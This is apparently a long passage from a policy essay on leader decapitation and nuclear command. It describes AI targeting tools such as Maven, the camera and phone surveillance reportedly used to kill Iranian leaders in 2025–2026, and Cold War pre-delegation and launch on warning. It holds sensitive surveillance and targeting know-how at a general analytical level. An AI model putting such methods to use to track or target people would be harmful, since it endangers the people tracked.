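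The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for the warhead. For fiscal 2027 the department requested $99.794 million for a budget line that covers the new weapon and studies for two other projects. In November 2026, a draft Senate spending bill added $77.108 million for a "B94", the first new designation for an American nuclear bomb in decades. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, thinks the B94 is probably the new weapon, though nobody has confirmed this. The sums are small for a nuclear programme, and the design is at an early stage.

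Congress stopped the last attempt at such a weapon, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), supporters had argued that threatening leadership bunkers would deter hostile states, while critics feared that the weapon would make nuclear use more likely and push other countries to build their own nuclear weapons. The agency in charge of the new weapon makes much the same argument as the supporters did, that adversaries must not be able to put "their most valued assets beyond the reach" of American nuclear forces. For a leader in such a bunker, those assets include his own life. If he believes the weapon will work, he has another reason to arrange for retaliation that doesn't depend on him, even years before the weapon is ready.

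A bomber carrying a nuclear penetrator might be able to make a surprise attack. Bombers are slow, and the B-2s that hit Fordow in June 2025 flew for about 18 hours from Missouri. But B-2s are hard for radar to detect, so the country under attack might get no warning. Launch on warning would then be useless, though pre-delegated launch authority could still work. The B-2s that hit Fordow also had help, since Israel had spent more than a week wrecking Iran's air defences. A similar campaign against a nuclear power would itself be a warning.

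Ballistic missiles are much faster, but the warheads on American ones are not built to penetrate the ground. The larger warhead on the Trident submarine missile has a yield usually estimated at 455 kilotons. By the council's figures, a surface explosion of that warhead would have about an even chance of destroying an ordinary tunnel some 145 metres down in granite. Leaders sheltering deeper than that have less to fear from missiles, which arrive in minutes, than from the slower weapons, which take most of a day.

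South Korea has built a conventional weapon, the Hyunmoo-5, that combines a heavy penetrating warhead with a missile's speed. It showed the missile in public in October 2024, as part of its plans to threaten North Korea's leaders. South Korean reports put the missile's weight at about 36 tonnes and the warhead's at about eight, many times that of an ordinary ballistic missile's warhead. In October 2025 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said that deployment would begin by the end of that year.

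According to some reports, the Hyunmoo-5 can reach bunkers more than 100 metres underground. That is plausible in clay but very hard to believe in granite. An eight-tonne warhead striking at two kilometres per second would have kinetic energy equal to about four tonnes of TNT, not counting its explosive. That is huge for a conventional weapon, but less than a thousandth of the energy of even a five-kiloton nuclear bomb. Against a command post deep in a mountain, the missile's best use would be to bury the entrances and destroy the antennas.

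The Hyunmoo-5 missile's speed may be more important than how deep it can penetrate. It could hit Pyongyang within minutes of launch, while the GBU-57 bomb needs a bomber overhead. A sufficiently deep bunker would protect North Korea's leaders from the missile, but only if they were already inside.

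## What AI adds to finding leaders and command posts

Leaders spend most of their time outside their bunkers. An attacker who can't break into a deep command post may try to kill leaders when they are somewhere less protected, as Israel did in Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Artificial intelligence helped Israel search more video, phone records and other data than human staff could review. But Israel and the United States had spent years gaining access to that data, and Iran still fired back after both attacks. A nuclear-armed state would also be a much harder and more dangerous target than Iran.

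### Four tasks

To attack a command post, an enemy has to locate the site, learn its purpose and layout, find out who will be inside and when, and get a suitable weapon there before those people leave. Machine learning can help with all of these tasks, but each needs different data.

Locating a site usually means searching more images than people can look through. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review what its satellites photographed in a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, gives this figure to show why the Pentagon wanted Maven, its main AI software for finding and striking targets. Maven's image-recognition programs learn from examples what a type of target looks like, then put a box around anything similar for an analyst to check. They can't find a site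 that no sensor has recorded, and they may miss one that looks unlike the examples. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists poor training data as a technical problem with using AI in this field, and correctly labelled pictures of a rival's hidden command posts are presumably scarce.

An image rarely shows what a building is for, so software can combine images with intercepted calls, radar and documents to work it out. The version of Maven used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Another method, social network analysis, treats people or phones as points and their contacts as lines between them, then looks for points that connect many of the others. An ordinary-looking office that a dozen generals keep calling may be a command post. If its staff use couriers or an untapped buried cable, the method has few contacts to analyze.

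A command post's layout determines where a bomb has to hit. A program can learn to approximate a slow physical simulation of blast and ground shock, fast enough for planners to try thousands of combinations of weapon and aim point. Its predictions are only as good as the floor plan and the rock data, and the floor plan of a foreign bunker usually has to be stolen. Israel did something similar in Iran when it broke into databases that Iran's security forces kept on their crisis headquarters and fallback sites for leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*.

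Intelligence officers build a "pattern of life", a model of a person's or site's routine, to predict who will be inside a command post. Software links sightings of the same car, phone or face over weeks, works out the usual times and routes, and flags anything unusual. Older video tools could search for only a few dozen preset things, such as a number plate. Newer ones accept requests in ordinary language, so an officer can ask for a car that has passed the same spot several times or two men handing over a bag. A co-founder of Airis, which sells such a system, says in The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) that AI has cut this kind of work from days to minutes within the past year. This is a seller's estimate, but officials in several countries described a similar advance. The model still needs a steady supply of new data, and it predicts well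 only while people keep to their habits.

The last task is to match a weapon to the target in time. Maven shows which aircraft and missiles are within reach, ranks them by factors such as distance and fuel, and lets an officer order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 American soldiers using it performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that Maven can list targets by type, including senior commanders, and draw up a new list within minutes of processing the damage reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, as saying that people always make the final decision to shoot. However fast the planning, a bomber still has to be within range and get past any working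 air defences.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began its attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 with small explosive drones that its commandos had reportedly hidden there months earlier. The drones hit air-defence radars and communications. Minutes later, more than 200 aircraft struck over 100 targets, including senior commanders, as CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes.

The search for those commanders had begun in October 2024. In Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer who helped choose the targets said that his colleagues used AI to sift the data they had collected, and that he drew up a list of Iranian generals with details of where they worked and spent their free time. Another official in the article said that spies had also identified members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and top nuclear scientists.

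Much of the selection was ordinary desk work. An Israeli "decapitation team" cut its list of scientists from 400 names to 100, mainly by using documents that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had stolen from an Iranian archive in 2018. Iran later said that Israel had killed 13 scientists. Deccan Herald's *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link* reports these details and says that Israel found many of its targets by tracking the phones of drivers and bodyguards. Iranian commanders had mostly given up mobile phones, but their drivers and bodyguards had not, and some even posted on social media. Fear of assassination had led Khamenei to order larger bodyguard details, which gave Israel more phones to track.

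Israel's planners wanted to hit 20 to 25 people in the opening strike because they expected the survivors to be more careful. One target was Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's missile force. Accounts of his death conflict. Deccan Herald reported that Israeli aircraft hit a bunker where he had taken refuge with other commanders, while a former senior Israeli officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Other officials told the Inquirer that missiles had changed course in flight to follow commanders. If that is true, Israel had almost live information about where they were, but the disagreement over such a prominent case is a reason not to rely heavily on these reports.

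A strike three days later shows how an attacker can complete most of the tasks and still fail. On 16 June Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker about 30 metres under a mountainside in western Tehran. The participants, including President Masoud Pezeshkian, arrived in separate cars without phones, but a guard outside apparently had a phone despite a new ban. Soon after the meeting began, Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the entrances. Israel had correctly identified the place, the people and the time, but the strike killed only guards. The power failed and the room filled with dust, and Pezeshkian dug through the debris with his hands until everyone could crawl out.

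### The killing of Ali Khamenei

President Trump said during the June war that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding and could have killed him. The war let American intelligence watch how Khamenei and the Revolutionary Guard moved and communicated under pressure. A former American official says in The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* that the CIA used this knowledge to track him better over the following months and predict where he would go.

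For much of the previous year, Israel had monitored the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers. It had also hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before, according to The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*. One camera near the leadership compound showed where the bodyguards parked their cars. Algorithms added each bodyguard's address, shifts and route to work to a file on him, along with the most important detail, the name of the official he usually protected. An observer could then infer much about an official's movements without seeing him. According to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, two anonymous sources separately told the Associated Press that hacked cameras had helped to plan the attack.

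Cameras were only one of hundreds of sources. Israeli officials also described breaches of payment systems and of the hubs through which Iran had routed its internet traffic so that it could cut off access during protests. They said a new, classified AI platform searched all this material for clues to the leaders' lives and movements. They did not explain how the platform works or give an example of a clue it had found, so its contribution is hard to judge from outside.

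In late February 2026, the CIA learned that senior officials would meet at the compound on the morning of Saturday the 28th, and that Khamenei would be there. The United States and Israel had planned to begin the war at night but moved the attack to catch him. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm independently where such an important target is and who is with him. The cameras and tapped phone networks showed officials on their way. Two people familiar with the operation said the Americans had more concrete intelligence from a human source.

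Israeli jets took off at about 6 a.m. Israeli time, and their missiles struck two hours and five minutes later, at around 9.40 in Tehran. The attackers had interfered with parts of about a dozen nearby phone masts so that anyone calling Khamenei's guards would get a busy signal. A former Israeli official said the attackers used up to 30 munitions. The attack killed Khamenei, the head of the Revolutionary Guard, the defence minister and many others. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, gives an estimate of 40 officials killed in the opening strikes.

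Khamenei died above ground in his residence, with members of his family, although a network of tunnels and bunkers lay beneath the compound. One person familiar with the operation said he had two bunkers that Israeli bombs could not have reached. Israel claimed six days later to have destroyed the bunker under the compound, but by then its aircraft could bomb central Tehran repeatedly. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was supreme leader a week later, survived partly because he had stepped into a garden.

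### How much of this was AI?

The best evidence that AI mattered comes from comparing Israel's spying with Iran's. Iran also hacked security cameras in Israel, and during the 2025 war it used some in Jerusalem to see damage that Israeli censors had kept off the air, which works when you already know where to look. According to people familiar with the matter, the Iranians could not process the continuous stream of images, so the cameras were much less useful to them for finding anyone. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who now directs Iran research at an Israeli institute, says AI let Israel exploit data it could always have collected but could not previously process.

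But Israel could find foreign leaders long before it had these tools. Its spies had penetrated the circles around Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser and Syria's Hafez al-Assad, but Israeli governments treated killing heads of state as off-limits. Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, thinks Hamas's attack of October 2023 changed this. Before the June 2025 war, officials had also raised the idea of striking Khamenei's inner circle, but set it aside because the two allies had agreed to put Iran's nuclear programme first. More than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials said killing Khamenei was a political decision and not simply a technological achievement.

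Khamenei also made himself unusually easy to kill. Williams (2026), in *'Thought they'd never be caught'*, recalls that he had reportedly retreated to a bunker during the June war, but in February he met his advisers above ground while an American armada waited nearby. Talks with Washington may have reassured him, as talks seem to have reassured Iranian officials before the June attack. Some Iran experts said he expected to die a martyr. A senior Israeli official with access to intelligence on Iran's leaders said nobody could explain his behavior.

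The hunt for Yahya Sinwar, the head of Hamas, suggests that a more careful target is harder to find. Israel and its allies spent vast resources looking for him in Gaza, a small territory under intense surveillance, and even tried to pick out his long stride in crowds, but they failed for a year. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter, and the drone that filmed his last moments did not identify him behind his scarf and goggles.

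The public record depends heavily on anonymous officials, who have reasons to distort it. An intelligence service that credits a secret computer system draws attention away from its informants. Iran's commanders also have a reason to blame technology, because otherwise they would have to admit how many of their colleagues were traitors. The Revolutionary Guard's new chief said after the June war that Israel got most of its intelligence from technology, but a former Iranian vice-president said that infiltrators had reached the highest levels of decision-making.

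AI probably contributed less to the killing of Khamenei than to the killings of officials below him. Two of the world's strongest intelligence services would have watched a supreme leader closely even without AI, and the decisive report about his meeting seems to have come from a person. But Israel's military counted more than 250 other senior officials killed within about a month, and tracking that many people at once used to overwhelm human analysts. Israel was also helped by drones, which it could keep over Iran at all hours because it had crippled the country's air defences at the start of the war.

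### The empty hall in Qom

On 3 March Israel bombed the offices in Qom of the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader. An Israeli defence official said that day that the strike came during the vote count and was meant to stop the assembly from choosing a successor, according to Iran International's *Israel bombs council during vote count for Iran's next supreme leader* (2026). Ynet's *Iran denies strike on council voting for Khamenei successor* quotes a security official who said that far fewer than 88 members were inside. Iranian news agencies denied that any meeting had taken place there. One said that the building was not in use, and another that the members were voting remotely, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Israel strikes Iran’s Assembly of Experts site as succession vote looms*.

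The members had in fact met online, and none were hurt. An Israeli defence official later told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Israel had meant to prevent the meeting, not to kill them. This fits the first statement about the strike's aim. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that voting was under way inside, or with OPB's *Israel hits Iran's oil depots as clerics say consensus reached* (2026), which reports that Israel's military publicly threatened on 8 March to target those taking part in the selection. The later explanation may be true, but it also makes a failed strike look successful.

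If Israel did expect to find the clerics in their hall, it identified the right building but was wrong to expect them there. An assembly usually meets in the same place, but three days after Khamenei's death its members had good reason to avoid it. Predictions based on routine work best on the first day of attacks, before the targets change their habits.

Qom also matters for devolution, because a state that relies on devolution would have to protect both the successor and the people who choose or confirm him.

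### False positives and missing command posts

On the first day of the 2026 war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American maps were out of date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites sources who told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old information.

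AI's part in this is unclear. Klare cites a preliminary American military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Fast software can worsen an error it didn't introduce. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have struck before Maven, and a person who has to approve targets at that rate may stop checking each one carefully. In a war with a nuclear power, a record this outdated could cause the mistaken strike on nuclear command that Press warns about.

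False positives are a bigger problem when the real targets are rare. Suppose a country has 30 mobile command posts disguised as lorries, among 100,000 vehicles of the same type. A program that correctly flags 99% of command posts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary lorries would flag about 30 command posts and about 1,000 ordinary lorries, so about 97% of its alerts would be wrong.

The attacker can demand confirmation from further sources, such as radar or intercepted signals. If each is equally good and their errors are independent, the results look like this:

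| Checks a vehicle must pass | Ordinary lorries wrongly listed | Chance that all 30 command posts are listed |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 1,000 | 74% |
| Two | about 10 | 55% |
| Three | probably none | 40% |

Each extra check rules out more innocent lorries, but it also raises the chance of missing a real command post. An air force fighting a conventional war will usually accept that trade-off because it can hunt for the ones it missed the next day, but an attacker trying to stop nuclear retaliation can't. Bombing everything that a single sensor flags would take about a thousand weapons and still leave a one-in-four chance of having missed a command post. Decoys would make all these numbers worse, since a good one is designed to fool several sensors at once.

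In reality the attacker wouldn't know that there were 30. It could estimate the total by comparing two lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. If satellites find 20 command posts, informants name 18, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15, or 24. The two lists together contain 23, so the attacker would conclude that about one is missing. But the estimate is reliable only if both methods have a fair chance of finding every command post. If the enemy built one in deep secrecy, hid it from satellites and never mentioned it to ordinary officers, the estimate would miss it, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

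### What carries over to a nuclear-armed state

Some of what happened in Tehran could happen in Moscow or Beijing. Foreign intelligence services can try to hack the networked cameras in any capital that has thousands of them, and guards and drivers everywhere have phones. Russia was worried enough to shut down parts of the separate camera system that protects Vladimir Putin and his aides, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Engineers then tried to seal it off from the internet before turning it back on. In May the head of Russia's security service, Alexander Bortnikov, told regional officials that the killings in Iran were a warning, and blamed "backdoors" in Tehran's surveillance software. A Ukrainian hacker says that he and others still regularly get into cameras around the Kremlin, but he wouldn't say whether Ukraine can analyse the footage at scale.

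City cameras are much less help in finding a command vehicle in a forest, and finding it once isn't enough because it can move. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 83 kilometres away by the end of a flight as long as the one Israeli jets made to reach Khamenei. Even in the 30 minutes a ballistic missile might take, the lorry could go 20 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to watch it continuously and redirect the weapon in flight. Israel could keep drones over Iran to do this, but an attacker would have to fight its way into Russian or Chinese airspace first, which would warn the government under attack.

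Iran's missile launchers are a useful test because they too are hidden vehicles. The United States and Israel used Maven to hunt them for weeks, with total control of the air and no fear of nuclear retaliation. RUSI cites reported American assessments that Iran could still field up to 70 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers. Some of those had been safe underground, so the figure doesn't measure how well AI finds vehicles in the open. But an attacker facing nuclear missiles would need to know about the ones in tunnels too.

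Air defences would matter less in a first strike on a leader than in the hunt that followed. Israel has used the Sparrow missile, which can reportedly hit a target as small as a dining table from more than 1,000 kilometres away, far beyond the reach of Iranian defences. A nuclear power would have better radars and might see such missiles coming. Its leaders would then have minutes to guess whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Pakistan's government says it faced this problem in 2025 with far less time.

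Killing the leader also didn't stop Iran from retaliating. By the next day it had fired on Israel and several of its Arab neighbours. Iran's foreign minister said the military's units were "somehow isolated" and were acting on orders given in advance (Fortune, 2026). He had a motive to say so, since he was trying to calm the neighbours those units had hit. If he was right, Iran had something close to pre-delegation for its conventional missiles, and it worked. Israel could accept conventional retaliation, but a government that attacked a nuclear power's leaders and failed to destroy a few isolated units with similar orders might lose several cities.

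*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines, but doesn't test how much easier. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. The leader in AI could then build what a disarming strike requires faster than weaker states could build countermeasures. Enough cheap hardware might let an attacker watch every lorry at once, which better software alone can't do, but the attacker still wouldn't know whether its list of command posts was complete.

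The timing of the strikes on Iran may be their most relevant feature for nuclear powers. In both wars Israel hit Iran's leaders in the first minutes because it expected them to scatter or go underground once fighting started. Information about a leader's routine loses most of its value once he changes that routine, so an attacker is under pressure to use it early, perhaps during negotiations. The leader is then most exposed before he believes a war has begun, when a plan to delegate launch authority late in a crisis would not yet have taken effect.

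## How the United States and the Soviet Union responded during the Cold War

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials both worried that a surprise attack would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. Declassified papers and interviews with retired officials reveal much of how they responded. American presidents secretly authorised a few senior commanders to retaliate if nobody could reach the president. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for getting a launch order to its missiles after its leaders were dead. To that extent both governments loosened their control, as Steinbruner and Blair's work would suggest. But they also spent heavily on sturdier and more mobile command posts, and the American option to launch on warning seems to have come more from fear of losing missiles in their silos than from fear of losing the president.

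### Eisenhower's advance orders

President Dwight Eisenhower first authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons for air defence in April 1956, against aircraft attacking the United States or approaching its coasts. In May 1957 he approved a wider order, which also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. James Lay of the National Security Council compared the two orders in his 1958 *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The wider order could not take effect until officials had drafted detailed instructions, which Eisenhower approved in late 1959.

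Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Burr (2001), who edited the papers for the National Security Archive, lists the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among the recipients. The 1957 order let authority pass down as far as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but Eisenhower did not want it to go that far without his specific approval.

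What a commander could do depended on the attack. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson in a memo that the National Security Archive later obtained:

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threaten the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
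| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas, and the president is out of reach or catastrophic defeat is near | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States, and the president is out of reach | The head of Strategic Air Command orders an attack on Soviet territory |

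In the second and third cases, the commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as long as he could do so without losing his own forces.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed the head of Strategic Air Command to retaliate without reaching the president, on the grounds that an attack might disrupt communications. Set procedures first had to confirm that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred," so a warning alone was apparently not enough. His authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the Atlantic commander to tell his bomber crews that he might call them back before they reached their targets.

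Eisenhower worried most that a small incident would set off a large attack. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he imagined an enemy submarine firing two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier and wondered whether the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to save the rest of his force. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want turned into a major war. His advisers replied that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases.

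Lay noticed that the draft let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union or its allies, and asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to governments allied with the United States, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

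John F. Kennedy kept the instructions in force. Johnson approved an updated version, code-named "Furtherance", in March 1964. He then publicly denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed. Bundy urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

Four years later, Johnson's advisers told him that the orders called for an all-out nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States (Burr 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous." In October 1968 Johnson approved new orders that allowed a limited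 response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

The papers do not show what Richard Nixon did with these orders. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that some form of pre-delegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

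### Fear of decapitation, or of bombers?

The rules for retaliation fit the fear of decapitation. Notes of a 1968 meeting, from the National Security Archive, record Defence Secretary Clark Clifford telling President Johnson that the orders are for a case in which the president "has been killed or cannot be found", and are meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command.

The air-defence rules were meant to let commanders fire in time. American war plans relied on thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons to stop Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive (2010). A commander had only minutes to use them before the bombers got through, so he could not wait for permission even if the president was alive. The 1956 and 1957 orders both came before the Soviet Union's first successful test of an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, so missiles that could destroy Washington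 with little warning can't be why Eisenhower began delegating authority, though they gave later presidents a reason to keep the orders.

The rules for forces overseas reflected a third concern. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major European war, and a general about to lose his army might be unable to wait for approval from Washington. Burr thinks Eisenhower tolerated the risk because he didn't expect Soviet leaders to start a war that would destroy them.

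Deterring an attack on the president can't have been the main purpose of such orders, because they were secret. The first public reference to them that Burr knows of dates from the early 1980s.

### Burying the president or putting him in the air

In 1960 a Pentagon evaluation group called American command "fragmented, inelastic, fragile, and highly vulnerable to a surprise nuclear attack" (Burr, 2012, *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*). Planners considered mobility and hardening as ways to keep the president alive long enough to make a measured decision, according to the history blog Atomic Skies (2012).

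The most ambitious plan for sheltering the president underground was the Deep Underground Command Center, 3,500 feet (about 1,070 metres) below Washington. Charles Hitch, an assistant secretary of defence, sent Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, a memo about it in January 1962. According to The War Zone, it was to be a "superhard" post that the president could reach easily. Its designers wanted it to survive several direct hits from 300-megaton weapons. The National Research Council's later figures suggest the post would have been extremely hard to destroy, though the designers' goal may have been optimistic. If the rock was as good as granite, even an ordinary tunnel at that depth would have had about an even chance of surviving a surface explosion of roughly 140 megatons, nearly three times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

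In December 1963 McNamara approved planning for an austere version for about 50 people, according to *Documents from The LBJ Library and Museum, Austin, TX*. A month later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that they could not justify it as a military command centre and did not recommend including it in the command programme. The plan had faded away by the mid-1960s, while the military improved its command posts on aircraft and ships, according to The National Interest's *America Had a Crazy Plan to Survive Nuclear Armageddon*.

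Competition from aircraft and ships probably helped to end the bunker plan, along with the chiefs' opposition. Strategic Air Command also gave up on its own deep bunker, planned for a mine near Cripple Creek, Colorado. The cost estimate rose to $200 million and the opening date slipped from 1965 to 1969, so in 1963 the command chose an all-airborne system instead, according to *Deep Underground Support Center*. An aircraft was quicker to get and didn't need a surface antenna that could survive a nuclear explosion. The air force also had an obvious interest in choosing aircraft.

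Starting in February 1961, Strategic Air Command kept a Looking Glass command aircraft in the air continuously. The president had a separate airborne post, first a converted Boeing 707 and later a 747, according to The National Interest's *Revealed*. He had to reach it to use it, however, and in 1978 a Pentagon advisory board concluded that a president in Washington at the time of an attack could command the forces until he was killed, or try to escape and survive, "but not both".

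Looking Glass avoided that problem because a general was already on board. He still needed the authority and the codes to give an order, so an airborne command post was most useful alongside pre-delegation. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American military held all the codes required for an all-out attack. The stronger command system therefore depended partly on looser control over the weapons.

The studies of weaknesses in command led mostly to more spending. President Jimmy Carter raised planned spending on command and communications to $11.2 billion for fiscal 1982, and Ronald Reagan's budget for the following year gave them more than $14.7 billion. The Army Corps of Engineers began designing another deep command centre in 1977, but that project ended too.

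### How launch on warning became an option

American officials saw early on that the safety of leaders and the speed of a launch were connected. In a 1960 paper from the Executive Office of the President, officials asked whether shorter warning times should change both the plans for keeping decision-makers alive and the response to a warning. They doubted that the United States should launch missiles on warning alone, because nobody could call them back. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told an air force general in 1962 that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived an attack.

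The United States still developed the option to launch on warning, as the National Security Archive's collection on the subject shows. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above American missile fields to keep the missiles from launching. They thought firing on warning was the best military answer, but politically unacceptable. Warning satellites made it more practical in the early 1970s. Blair recalls practising it about a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, though it did not become a formal option in the war plan until October 1979.

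Most of the officials in the released papers were trying to protect the missiles. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a member of the American arms-control delegation, feared that accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each would be able to destroy the American silos. He saw three possible responses: acquiring a first-strike capability, launching on warning, or moving the whole missile force to sea. He called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Harold Brown argued in the early 1970s that the option to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive, and he put it into the war plan when he later became defence secretary.

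Weak command made it harder to launch on warning. A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. But in 1981 Pentagon analysts found that if an attack opened with submarine missiles, American command might come under attack only three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. An earlier Pentagon study had pointed out that relying on launch on warning would require a way to pass authority at once to a well-briefed successor if contact with the president failed.

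Fear of decapitation may have mattered more than the published record shows. Blair saw launch on warning partly as a way to act before command collapsed, but the Pentagon classified his study of the subject for Congress so highly that the Archive has been unable to find it.

Some officials valued launch on warning mainly for its effect on Soviet planners. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets". The air force wanted to launch a test missile in response to a satellite warning to make the capability more credible, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test. In a 1981 directive, Reagan said that the United States did not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave the Soviet Union very uncertain about what it would do.

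William Odom, an army officer on Carter's staff, thought the planners had chosen their targets badly. In 1979 he complained that the new option would fire missiles at Soviet silos that were already empty, and that the missiles' explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later attack.

### Pershing II and the watch for a surprise attack

Soviet officials had similar fears. In 1995 a Pentagon contractor completed a study based on interviews with retired Soviet generals and defence officials. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Virtually all of the interviewees had believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. One reason was that American missile silos stood close together with little protection overhead, so Soviet officers concluded that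 the United States planned to use the missiles first.

Soviet officials came to fear the Pershing II more than any other missile as a threat to their leaders. NATO announced in December 1979 that it would deploy the missile, and the United States began putting 108 of them in West Germany in late 1983. That was too few to destroy the Soviet Union's arsenal of about 1,400 intercontinental missiles, but the Pershings were accurate enough to destroy many of its command posts within roughly ten minutes of launch. The United States said they couldn't reach Moscow, but Soviet officials did not believe this. American submarines firing from waters near Europe could also leave Soviet leaders very little time to respond.

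Public Soviet complaints about the Pershing II are poor evidence of fear, because the Soviet government was trying to turn West Europeans against the deployment. The intelligence operation RYAN is better evidence because it was secret. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, announced that his agency and military intelligence would work together to watch for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack. Officers abroad had to look for clues such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual drives for blood donors. The VRYAN computer program was part of the same effort.

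RYAN began more than two years before the first Pershing II arrived, so it reflected a wider fear of surprise attack. It also suited the KGB by giving it an urgent mission. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. RYAN was meant to give the Soviet Union days of warning when it might otherwise have only minutes, but it was likely to find signs of an attack whether or not anyone was planning one.

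### Why Soviet planners preferred to wait

In the 1960s Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defence minister, and other military leaders thought retaliation after a surprise attack was nearly impossible, and wanted to be able to strike first if they saw one coming. This was the reaction Steinbruner feared. But political leaders then learned more about what a nuclear war would do. At a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. By then the leadership was pushing for harder silos and better command, so that it could retaliate after an attack.

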